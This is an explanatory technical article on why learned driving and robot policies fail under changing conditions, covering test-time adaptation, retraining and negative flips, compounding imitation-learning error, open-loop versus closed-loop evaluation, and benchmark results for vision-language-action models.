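Adaptation is harder on video because the statistics in the first step assume a varied batch. *NOTE* (2022) explains that averaging over a batch should cancel what is specific to each image and keep what the images share, such as the fog. If a car follows a lorry for a minute, every frame also shares the lorry, so subtracting the mean removes part of the evidence for it. Larger batches give less noisy estimates of μ and σ but take longer to fill. At ten frames a second, one camera needs 6.4 seconds to supply 64 images, and a car at 25 m/s travels 160 m in that time. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that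 adaptation was more stable in networks whose normalisation layers compute their statistics within each image.

### Resetting, and what has improved on it

Early tests were too short to reveal the problem. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built sequences of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption faded as another grew. At medium difficulty, an unadapted network classified 17.3% of images correctly. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised this to 27.9%, but Tent, which adds the entropy step, scored 1.4%. Among the more elaborate methods, only EATA, which penalises movement away from the original weights, did better than the unadapted network, at 35.4%. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, even EATA did worse than leaving the network unadapted.

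Their own method restored the original weights every 1,000 steps and reached 38.9% accuracy. It worked because accuracy peaked after only about 200 steps of adaptation and then declined gradually, so each reset lost little of the gain.

However, weather does not change on a fixed schedule. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes a method that resets a network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and restores only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. On the hardest of the long sequences, the full method reached 22.2% accuracy, versus 15.4% for fixed resets on the same base method.

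In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) examined another common safeguard, in which a second copy of the network, the teacher, supplies the targets from which the first copy, the student, learns. The teacher's weights are usually a running average of the student's, so the student's errors gradually enter the teacher too. If each step keeps 99.9% of the old average, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 5,000 steps. With one simple training objective, accuracy on the long sequences of Press and colleagues was 1.6% with the averaged teacher, 27.2% with a teacher whose weights were frozen, and 16.8% without adaptation.

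Freezing the teacher also holds back useful learning. When Sójka and colleagues froze one method's teacher on another long test, the method's score fell from 52.8% to 35.4%. With batches of 64 images, periodic resetting still had the best average of all the methods they compared. On image benchmarks, newer work has improved the timing of resets and slowed the build-up of errors, but simple periodic resetting remains hard to outperform.

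### Smaller, checked updates for cars and robots

Cars and robots can compare a prediction with what happened next, which is not possible with photographs. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines entropy with such a check. The method compares where the model predicted the car would be with where it went. It tests each weight change on that comparison and discards any that do not improve the prediction.

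Across six driving models with severe image noise, the method on average recovered 36.4% of the lost trajectory accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collision rate. For one model, UniAD, the collision rate was 0.29% on clean images, 0.95% on noisy ones and 0.72% on noisy ones after adaptation. Without the check, the rate after adaptation was 0.96%, no better than that of the unadapted model.

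These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. They come from recorded drives in which the original driver, not the planner under test, controlled the car, so the observed motion served as a slightly delayed example of good driving. A car in service follows its own plan, so its motion can match its prediction even when the plan is bad. Fang and colleagues also report a simulated run in which the adapted model controlled the car and avoided a collision that the unadapted model had, but one such case is weak evidence. The method also restores the original weights at the start of each recorded scene, so the main results don't show how it would behave over hours of driving.

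Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (2026) points out that most evaluations wait for the model to finish adapting before giving it the next batch, which is impossible in a moving car. Fang and colleagues found that adaptation took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame, but 47 milliseconds for UniAD, in which time a car moving at 25 m/s travels 1.2 m.

Robot researchers have also made updates smaller and easier to reverse. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a policy that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Adapting one small set of parameters for four tasks together lowered average success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while using a separate set for each task raised it to 66.1%. The full method therefore mixes several sets according to the scene. It tests every update on a copy while the old version controls the robot, and applies the update only if the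 updated copy predicts later camera observations better. In one set of simulated tasks, the full method raised success by 3.2 percentage points over simpler adaptation.

Other methods avoid changing a model's weights while it runs. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) stores successful movements and reuses them to guide a frozen policy. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) changes the set of paths a driving planner considers but not its weights. In *Juno* (2026), a real robot arm made 40 attempts in each new condition, adapted offline, and then ran with fixed weights. Its success rate rose from 40% to 65% under sensor noise and from 55% to 70% under changing light. These large gains required the robot to practise in each new condition first, which a car entering a fog bank cannot do.

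### Retraining on data from the field

Retraining follows a cycle of logging, selection, labelling, training and release. A car's sensors produce too much data to upload in full, so onboard software typically saves short clips around events such as hard braking or a human takeover. Engineers then select useful clips, such as every clip of a lorry stopped in fog, and remove near-duplicates. People or large offline models label the clips. An object too indistinct to identify at 60 m may be clearly a lorry at 20 m, and software can copy that label back to the earlier frame. The engineers train a new version, test it on stored and simulated scenes, and release it in stages.

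The choice of which driving data to save limits what a model can learn from retraining. If a detector misses a stopped car in the next lane and the vehicle drives past without anyone braking, the software may save no data from the event. *AdaptAV* (2026) proposes running a larger model in the cloud to flag errors by the smaller one on the vehicle. This can catch some of these misses, but not those that both models make.

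Updating one part of a system can also make another part perform worse. For example, an updated perception network may represent the same scene with different internal numbers from those the planner was trained on. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining the later parts from scratch, fine-tuning them, or inserting a small layer that converts the new numbers into the old form.

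### Forgetting and negative flips

If engineers train a network only on the new foggy clips, the updates change weights that it also uses on clear days, and the training data has no clear-day examples to correct the resulting errors. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning forgetting, and *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites 1989 work on it by McCloskey and Cohen. In *H2C* (2025), a model that forecasts the paths of road users had a 28.76% higher miss rate on an earlier task after training on later ones. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored older examples into the new training data.

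Researchers disagree about how badly large robot policies forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these policies retain earlier skills surprisingly well. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing evaluations systematically overestimate this resistance to forgetting, and that replay works well only with the right settings.

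Even a better model can fail where its predecessor succeeded. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a test set has 9,900 ordinary scenes and 100 with an overturned lorry (the figures are invented):

| | Old model correct | Newly right | Newly wrong | New model correct |
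|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes (9,900) | 9,405 | 300 | 102 | 9,603 |
| Overturned lorries (100) | 90 | 2 | 52 | 40 |
| All scenes (10,000) | 9,495 | 302 | 154 | 9,643 |

Overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.4%, but accuracy on overturned lorries falls from 90% to 40%. The negative flip rate, 154 in 10,000 or about 1.5%, also looks harmless, so the fault shows up only in a separate count for the rare scenes.

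Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, looked for such changes in two learned driving planners. They treated one version of each planner as the deployed model, trained it further on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another, and had the updated models drive in simulation. In 24 runs, no final version measurably improved on the deployed one. The deployed version of the weaker planner, PlanTF, passed 32 of the 56 test scenes. Across PlanTF's 12 runs, further training turned 146 of 384 passes into failures (38%) and 56 of 288 failures into passes (19%).

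Forgetting explains part of this. Full retraining of PlanTF on one group at a time cut its driving score from 0.528 to 0.258, while training on all groups together left it at 0.480. Replay prevented most of the damage to the stronger planner in the main run, where it scored 0.823 before the updates, 0.828 after updates with replay, and 0.318 after updates without it. But joint training did not beat the deployed versions either, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used one training recipe on re-sorted public recordings, and their main test could detect only fairly large changes, so the results do not show that carmakers' updates fail. They do show that it is unsafe to approve an update because it matches recorded human driving more closely, which is a common release check. The updated PlanTF drove worse in simulation than the deployed version in all 12 runs, even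 though it matched the recorded driving better in six of them.

Engineers can reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to reproduce the old one's answers, or by combining the predictions of several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter method that caps the flip rate during training. Limiting flips may slow learning. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, protecting old classes can leave the model poor at new ones.

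### Testing a system that keeps changing

Test results apply only to the model version that was tested. In the main PlanTF runs, an update changed the pass or fail result in an average of 26 to 29% of the scenes outside the group it trained on, although the overall pass rate for those scenes fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. An engineer who saw only the overall rate might apply the old safety evidence to a model that drives substantially differently. Waymo's school bus recall, in which a change to behaviour prediction exposed a fault, shows that this risk exists in practice.

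Retraining at least leaves the model fixed between releases, so the maker can repeat the tests. Li and colleagues recommend choosing between each candidate and the deployed version by their performance in simulated driving, and counting the scenes that the deployed version passed but the candidate fails. They also advise measuring how much results vary by chance, because two runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes.

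With test-time adaptation, two cars that leave the depot with identical software can have different weights an hour later. Investigators could reconstruct the model that was driving during a crash if each car saved snapshots of the changed weights. The method of Fang and colleagues adjusts about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters, so each snapshot would take roughly 120 kilobytes. Testing the adapted model beforehand is much harder, because its weights depend on the route and the weather. Fang and colleagues keep each update close to a running average of earlier weights, but that average can drift away from the tested model. A fixed limit on how far the weights can move from their tested values would contain the drift, but engineers would still need evidence that every model within the limit drives safely.

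## How small errors grow when a learned policy controls a vehicle

A driving policy can match recorded human driving closely and still drive badly. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s and its policy lets it head 1° to the left of the lane's direction. The car then moves sideways at 0.44 m/s. If it is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its left side reaches the lane line after about two seconds.

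Open-loop evaluation, which tests a policy on recorded driving, would miss how small steering errors grow. It gives the policy one recorded frame, compares its answer with what the driver did, and moves on to the next recorded frame, in which the car is still well centred. In closed loop, the policy's answer steers the car, so after a small error the next frame shows the road from a car that already points slightly the wrong way. Careful drivers rarely produce such frames, so the training data contains few of them, and the policy's next answer is likely to be worse.

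### How the cost can grow with the square of the drive

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each recorded frame of an expert's driving as a separate training example. Suppose each step of a drive is given a penalty from 0 (no problem) to 1 (failure). *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the policy's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to εT².

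To see why, let e_t be the policy's error rate at step t in the states the expert would reach. These rates average ε, so they add up to εT. Until the policy's first wrong action, the car passes through the same states as it would with the expert driving, so the probability that the first wrong action comes at step t is at most e_t. After that, the car may be in states that no recording contains, where nothing limits the error. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them. Therefore

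extra cost ≤ (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T) · T = εT · T = εT².

If ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 (a drive of 100 seconds at ten decisions a second), the bound is 1,000 costly steps, which is the whole drive. A policy can reach this bound if it is always wrong at the first step and right in every later state the expert reaches. Its error rate on the recordings is then one in 1,000, but each of its own drives may fail from the start. Lecture slides from Harvard give a similar example with only three states. If errors are instead independent and equally likely at every step, 63% of drives contain at least one. If the car also never recovers from an error, an average of about 368 steps per drive are costly.

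### Correcting the policy where it goes wrong

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
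4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the resulting policy errs in a fraction ε of the states it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a drive of T steps, the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step replaces only the expert's action at that step, and the policy's action is wrong with an average probability of ε, in which case it adds at most u. Going from a drive entirely by the expert to one entirely by the policy takes T such changes, so the total penalty rises by at most uεT.

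With the same numbers and u = 1, the bound is one costly step in the whole drive. If the expert needs two seconds to bring the car back into its lane, u is about 20 and the bound is 20 costly steps. If the error puts the car in a ditch, even the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT², so DAgger helps most where mistakes are reversible.

The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is measured over different states in the two bounds. A policy that errs in 0.1% of well-centred frames may err more often across the wider range of states it reaches itself. DAgger guarantees only that, after enough rounds, one of its policies performs about as well on the states it reaches as the best available policy does on all the data collected.

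Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. A policy trained only on a human player's laps did not improve with more of them, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 training rounds of about 1,000 frames each.

### When copying alone is enough, and when it is much worse

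The bound of εT² takes the error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyses how many recorded drives a policy needs, and its result is more favourable to plain imitation. The policy is trained with the log loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Summed over a drive, this loss measures how likely the policy is to reproduce the whole drive without a slip. With n recorded drives and N candidate policies, the chance of a slip anywhere in a drive falls to roughly (log N)/n, whatever the drive's length. A slip adds at most T to the cost, so the expected extra cost is of the order of T(log N)/n, which grows only linearly with T. If one drive in 1,000 contains a slip, the extra cost over 1,000 steps averages at most one step, the same as in the DAgger example.

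This result holds only if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the same network acts at every step, and one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary, growth with T² is unavoidable in general, although growth can again be linear if mistakes are recoverable. Human drivers' choices vary, and drivers also notice things outside a camera's view, so road driving does not strictly meet the conditions. Foster and colleagues expect expert corrections during training to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

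In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. They considered stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, and a smooth, deterministic expert. In some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from recordings of the expert has a larger error in use than on those recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

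In an invented example, a system's deviation from the centre line shrinks by 2% per step without any correction. The expert adds no correction near the line, but the learned policy mistakenly adds back 3% of the deviation. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.01, so over 1,000 steps it grows by a factor of about 21,000, from a hundredth of a millimetre to 21 cm. The mistake is hard to see in the recordings because the expert stays so close to the line that 3% of the deviation is almost nothing. The actual proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data but need different corrections. A policy that copies the expert closely makes one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own.

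The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. Foster and colleagues count how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. If the only choices are left, straight and right, a policy can match the expert at nearly every step. But if steering is continuous, a policy that steers 2.01° when the expert steers 2.00° has made an error. Even a well-trained policy with continuous actions is therefore wrong almost all the time by this measure, so a bound that holds only for small error rates does not apply. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the distance between actions, which can be tiny and still grow. Their result also describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and its shortfall against the expert, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

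Learned policies can avoid exponential error growth in stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues found that it helps to output several actions at once (action chunking) or to sample actions from a diffusion model, a type of generative network. They also proved that plain cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and the recordings spread widely enough around the usual path. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding actions to a fixed set of values can reduce the growth to quadratic if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can always avoid exponential growth.

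### Scores on logs against scores in closed loop

The simplest open-loop score is path error, the average distance between the positions a policy plans and those the human driver then reached. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published path errors for seven planners with their driving scores in the simulator CARLA and found no significant correlation. UniAD had the lowest path error (0.73 m) but the second-worst driving score (37.7 out of 100), while Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score (65.9) with a path error of 0.92 m. Compounding error is only one possible reason for this mismatch. Guan and colleagues point out that path error also penalises valid alternatives, such as passing a parked lorry a second later than the recorded driver did. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026)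 adds that a path can lie close to the recorded one and still be hard for the car's controller to follow.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks each four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes. The main exception, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, probably because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for slowness. Eight planners is a small sample, and repeated runs of one planner can differ by about five points.

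In Waymo's technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), closed-loop failures within one family of models fell along a power law as training compute rose, much as open-loop error on logged driving did. Log scores may therefore predict closed-loop performance fairly well when a developer enlarges one design, but less well when the developer compares different designs.

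However, a good NAVSIM score can hide a basic weakness. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, collected 269 ordinary left and right turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets. On NAVSIM's own turns, four leading models planned successfully in 86 to 95% of cases. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same models passed 9 to 68%:

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
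|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

In failed turns, the car typically left the road or hit something beside it. Only one in ten involved a collision with another vehicle. Models also did best on the simulator their developers had trained or reported on, with an average pass rate of 64%, compared with 36% on the other two. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar images and routes rather than compounding error.

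To isolate how errors compound, Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, angles and speeds. For most models, 23 to 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The approach to the junction explained little of the difference because the models had corrected most of the initial offset before they got there. The drives diverged inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted and the model corrected it too little.

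Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was towards one side. That side differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction fixed three.

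The theory depends on how much worse planning becomes in states the policy reaches itself. On AlpaSim turns, garage's plan left a 1 m wide corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when it was where garage had driven it. The tests of heading cover only three models, and the side on which turns fail also depends on the simulator's controller.

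### A brake light that predicts braking

A policy can also learn a rule that works on recordings only because a human was driving. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example, in which a camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is a result of braking, but it also strongly predicts braking in the next frame, so a policy may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road. Researchers call this causal confusion.

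Suppose the driver brakes for 40 consecutive frames out of every 800, and a light visible in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.75% of the time. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the rule would score just as well on them. An expert's corrections would help, because they would include frames with an obstacle ahead and the light off, paired with the instruction to brake.

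Even when the dashboard is hidden, a policy can predict braking from the car's past motion, because a car that is slowing down usually continues to slow down. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites driving policies that scored better on held-out recordings when they could use the car's past positions, but drove worse. Such cues also help planners without cameras on recorded drives. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that a camera-based planner's advantage over two camera-free ones was much larger in closed loop, where the planners controlled the car, than in open loop, where they were scored against recordings. This was partly because the human-driven car's recorded motion was available only at the first step in closed loop.

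### What each remedy needs from an environment model

DAgger requires views from places where no recorded car has been, and an expert who can say what to do there. Developers usually get both from a simulator. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters in the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system not designed for junctions. They trained it first on logs and then with DAgger, using a path back to the human driver's line as the correct answer. Its pass rate on AlpaSim turns rose from 19% to 51% after training on logs, and to 76% after DAgger. Over both stages, its pass rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, which they had not used for training. Without the samples from the policy's own states, the three rates were 9 to 15 percentage points lower.

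The expert that corrects a learning policy can give bad advice. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) used an expert program that knows the exact position of every simulated road user, yet about 30% of the plans it suggested in the moments before a collision would still have led to a crash. The researchers let the program steer around obstacles as well as brake, hid from it what the policy could not see, and had it take over close to the last moment when a collision was avoidable. The policy's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3% to 73.5%, and its score on much longer routes doubled from 22 to 44. The original program drove better than the modified one (92% success against 82%), but a policy trained with it in the usual way reached only 66.7%. Advice seems to be less useful when it depends on information the learner lacks. To predict whether a crash is avoidable, the method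 assumes that other road users will not react, so it also relies on a simplified model of the environment.

Recovery data is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Engineers push the car off its line and record the way back, so they need to know in advance which errors the policy will make. Gao and colleagues added such data after the DAgger stage. The retrained policy completed 23 of 27 turns in which they pushed the car, compared with 14 for a policy trained for equally long without the new data. On turns without a push, its pass rate was no higher on any of the three simulators and was 17 percentage points lower on HUGSIM. It had learned to follow the navigation route back to the lane, which worked where the route was accurate, but Odyssey's routes can be metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven cleanly before retraining, it drove only two cleanly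 afterwards, but 11 when the researchers supplied an accurate route. This resembles causal confusion, although the result comes from one model and mostly single training runs.

In reinforcement learning, the policy practises in the states its own actions produce and needs no expert. It does need a reward that describes good driving, a simulator fast enough for a very large number of drives, and simulated road users that react plausibly. The policy can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Training on recorded frames avoids the simulator, but the policy then no longer practises in the states its own actions produce. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which such training could increase progress but reduce safety margin. Published results do not yet clearly favour one method. On Bench2Drive, TakeVLA, which combines expert takeovers with reinforcement learning,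 succeeded on 73.7% of routes, about the same as RoG-DAgger. MindDrive, which relies on reinforcement learning in simulation, reached 55.1%, but it uses a different network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method.

Replanning requires no further training. The car makes a new plan several times a second and follows only the beginning of each, so it can respond to a gust of wind or a wrong forecast. However, each new plan comes from the same policy and starts from a state that the policy's earlier errors produced. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, infrequent replanning did not explain the failed turns. Replanning works better if something outside the policy checks or repairs the plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* describes one such repair, which adjusts the planned path so that the car can follow it. The method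 won a closed-loop driving challenge on HUGSIM. Such a repair needs a model of how the car responds to steering and braking, and that response changes with the grip of the road.

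## How robot policies fail when physics, objects or layouts change

A car can measure the distance to a stopped object correctly, brake hard and still hit it, because braking distance depends on the grip of the road. From speed v, a car under full braking covers

d = v²/(2μg),

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². At 25 m/s, that is about 40 m on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 106 m on packed snow (μ = 0.3). In the earlier example, with an object 60 m ahead and half a second before braking starts, the car stops after 52 m on the dry road. On the snow it hits the object at 18.6 m/s (67 km/h), and it would have needed 119 m to stop. The perception component made no mistake, and the policy did what had worked on every dry road in its training data.

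A robot can fail when friction changes, because friction affects how it responds to commands. It can also fail when the physics stays the same but the scene changes, for instance when someone moves a cup or knocks the camera.

### When commands stop having their usual effect

A machine's next state depends on its current state, its action, and physical parameters such as friction, load, wind and motor strength. Engineers write this as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, e), where e is the list of parameters. Training fits the policy to the values of e in the training data, and usually no sensor measures e directly.

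The effect of a parameter depends on what limits the machine. Mass does not appear in the braking formula, because a heavier car also presses its tyres harder onto the road. But if worn or undersized brakes can supply only a force F, the stopping distance becomes mv²/(2F), and a van with 20% more total mass needs 20% more distance to stop. Wind adds an external force, so a drone that has learned to hover in still air drifts until its controller tilts it into the wind. Wear changes e so slowly that nobody may notice until the arm starts to miss its target.

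Delay is more treacherous, since it can turn good corrections into harmful ones. Suppose an arm is 10 mm from its target and removes 70% of the error at each step. Without delay, the error shrinks to 3 mm and then 0.9 mm. If each command takes effect two steps late, the arm is always correcting an old error:

x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.7·x_{t−2}.

The arm overshoots to 13 mm on the far side, swings back to almost 16 mm on the near side, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the arm will settle only if it corrects less than about 62% of the error per step. A lost command is usually less serious, because the error stays the same for one step.

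Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested both faults on seven vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. In simulation, the models kept on average 48% of their normal success rate when commands arrived late and 70% when some commands went missing. Every model did worse with late commands than with missing ones. The size of the gap depends on how long the delays were and how many commands the test dropped, but it fits the arithmetic above. The models also kept 70% when objects moved differently from usual.

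### Moving the camera, the arm or the cup

Most tests of vision-language-action models change the scene but not the physics. They usually start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, on which leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a model can score this high without handling much change, because the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks and differ only in tiny shifts of the objects' starting positions.

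Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and changed one aspect of the scene at a time. Success rates for five of them, in percent, were:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera view | Arm's start pose | Object layout | Lighting | Background | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
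| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 |

In tests by Fei and colleagues, most models coped with a new table top or a different lamp but failed when the geometry changed. The researchers call the changes modest, though that is debatable for the camera, which they moved up to twice as far away and, in some tests, by tens of degrees around the scene.

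A policy trained with one fixed camera can learn to match each position in the image to a position on the table, which may explain why it does worse when the camera changes. If someone turns the camera by 15° in place, an object 1 m away appears where an object 27 cm to the side used to appear, and the arm reaches for the wrong place. A camera on the robot's wrist avoids part of the problem because it moves with the gripper and shows where the object is relative to the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, scored 59.7% under the camera changes, while a version without one scored 16.8%.

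The wrist camera probably also explains much of the tolerance to lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials. Light also mattered less than viewpoint in later simulations. Policies in *RoboLab* (2026) succeeded 90 to 100% of the time across a 500-fold range of light intensity, but usually needed the wrist camera close to its normal position. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), covering the wrist camera cut the success rate of the model π0.5 to 2%, while covering the external camera left it at 20%. Dirt or damage on the wrist camera's lens can therefore stop a robot that relies on it.

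### What a memorised motion looks like

Zhou and colleagues examined what the arm did when it failed. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still carried out the usual task. When they moved an object, the arm tended to reach for the object's old position. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator length units, and the newer π0.5's rate fell to zero after about 0.4.

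A policy that recognises a familiar scene and replays the motion that went with it would be expected to fail in these ways. As with the brake light on the dashboard, the recordings may not distinguish a good rule from a bad one. When the bottle stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration, a policy that locates the bottle and a policy that always reaches for that place have almost the same training error. Likewise, if each scene comes with only one instruction, the instruction gives the policy no information beyond what is in the image. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of LIBERO tasks with an empty instruction as with the real one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

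The wording of an instruction evidently does affect such models. When Chen and colleagues added competing content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, although it kept about two-thirds with some other changes to the wording. But the models do not reliably grasp the object that the instruction names.

Combined changes lower success rates more than separate tests suggest. This matters because in a real kitchen, the light, the clutter and the position of the mug all differ at once. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 61% of its normal success rate under the camera changes and 38% under the new start poses, so if the two effects were independent, it would keep 0.61 × 0.38, or about 23%, under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes and found that success was consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) found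 a similar decline across 12 models, whose mean robustness score fell from 16.5 when the changes came from one category to 2.9 when they came from three.

### Newer models and real arms

The best models usually no longer collapse as models did in 2025. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six newer models on LIBERO-Plus, and they averaged 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot. The most robust model scored at least 70% under each of the six kinds of change tested. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model trained only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks scored 96.75% on those tasks and 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants.

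Harsher tests still cause large drops in performance. The seven models' scores fell from 79–97% to 40–63% across the full set of 22 disturbances that Chen and colleagues applied. Two models with the same standard score of 95% ended up almost eight points apart, so that score does not predict which model will cope better. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% on the unfamiliar tasks that Xiao and colleagues set.

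All these figures come from simulators, where researchers can isolate and repeat each disturbance. Trials on real robot arms are far smaller, but they also show success rates falling. *OA-WAM* (2026) describes two tasks in which researchers shifted an external camera and turned it by 10 or 15°, with 20 trials for each task and policy. The success rates of two existing policies fell by 35 to 50 percentage points. The success rate of a new policy, which represents each object separately, fell by 20 points on one task and 30 on the other. In *One View, One Action* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 28.3% of 60 trials with new camera views or starting poses, and a policy designed to handle such shifts succeeded in 58.3%. Under normal conditions they succeeded in 72.5% and 77.5% of trials, though that comparison covered six tasks and the shifted one only three of them.

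### Robots in homes they have never seen

Robots trained by imitation can do useful work in unfamiliar homes, so they learn more than memorised motions. The company Physical Intelligence put robots running π0.5 in three homes that were absent from the training data and had them clear dishes, fill drawers and put away laundry. According to *π0.5* (2025), they succeeded consistently at tasks lasting two to five minutes, judged by the share of steps completed.

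The developers then trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same amount of data for each version, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, it was about as good as that of a model trained on the test homes themselves. However, this worked only when training also included the model's other training material, such as web images, web text and data from other robots. Without it, even the model trained on the test homes did much worse.

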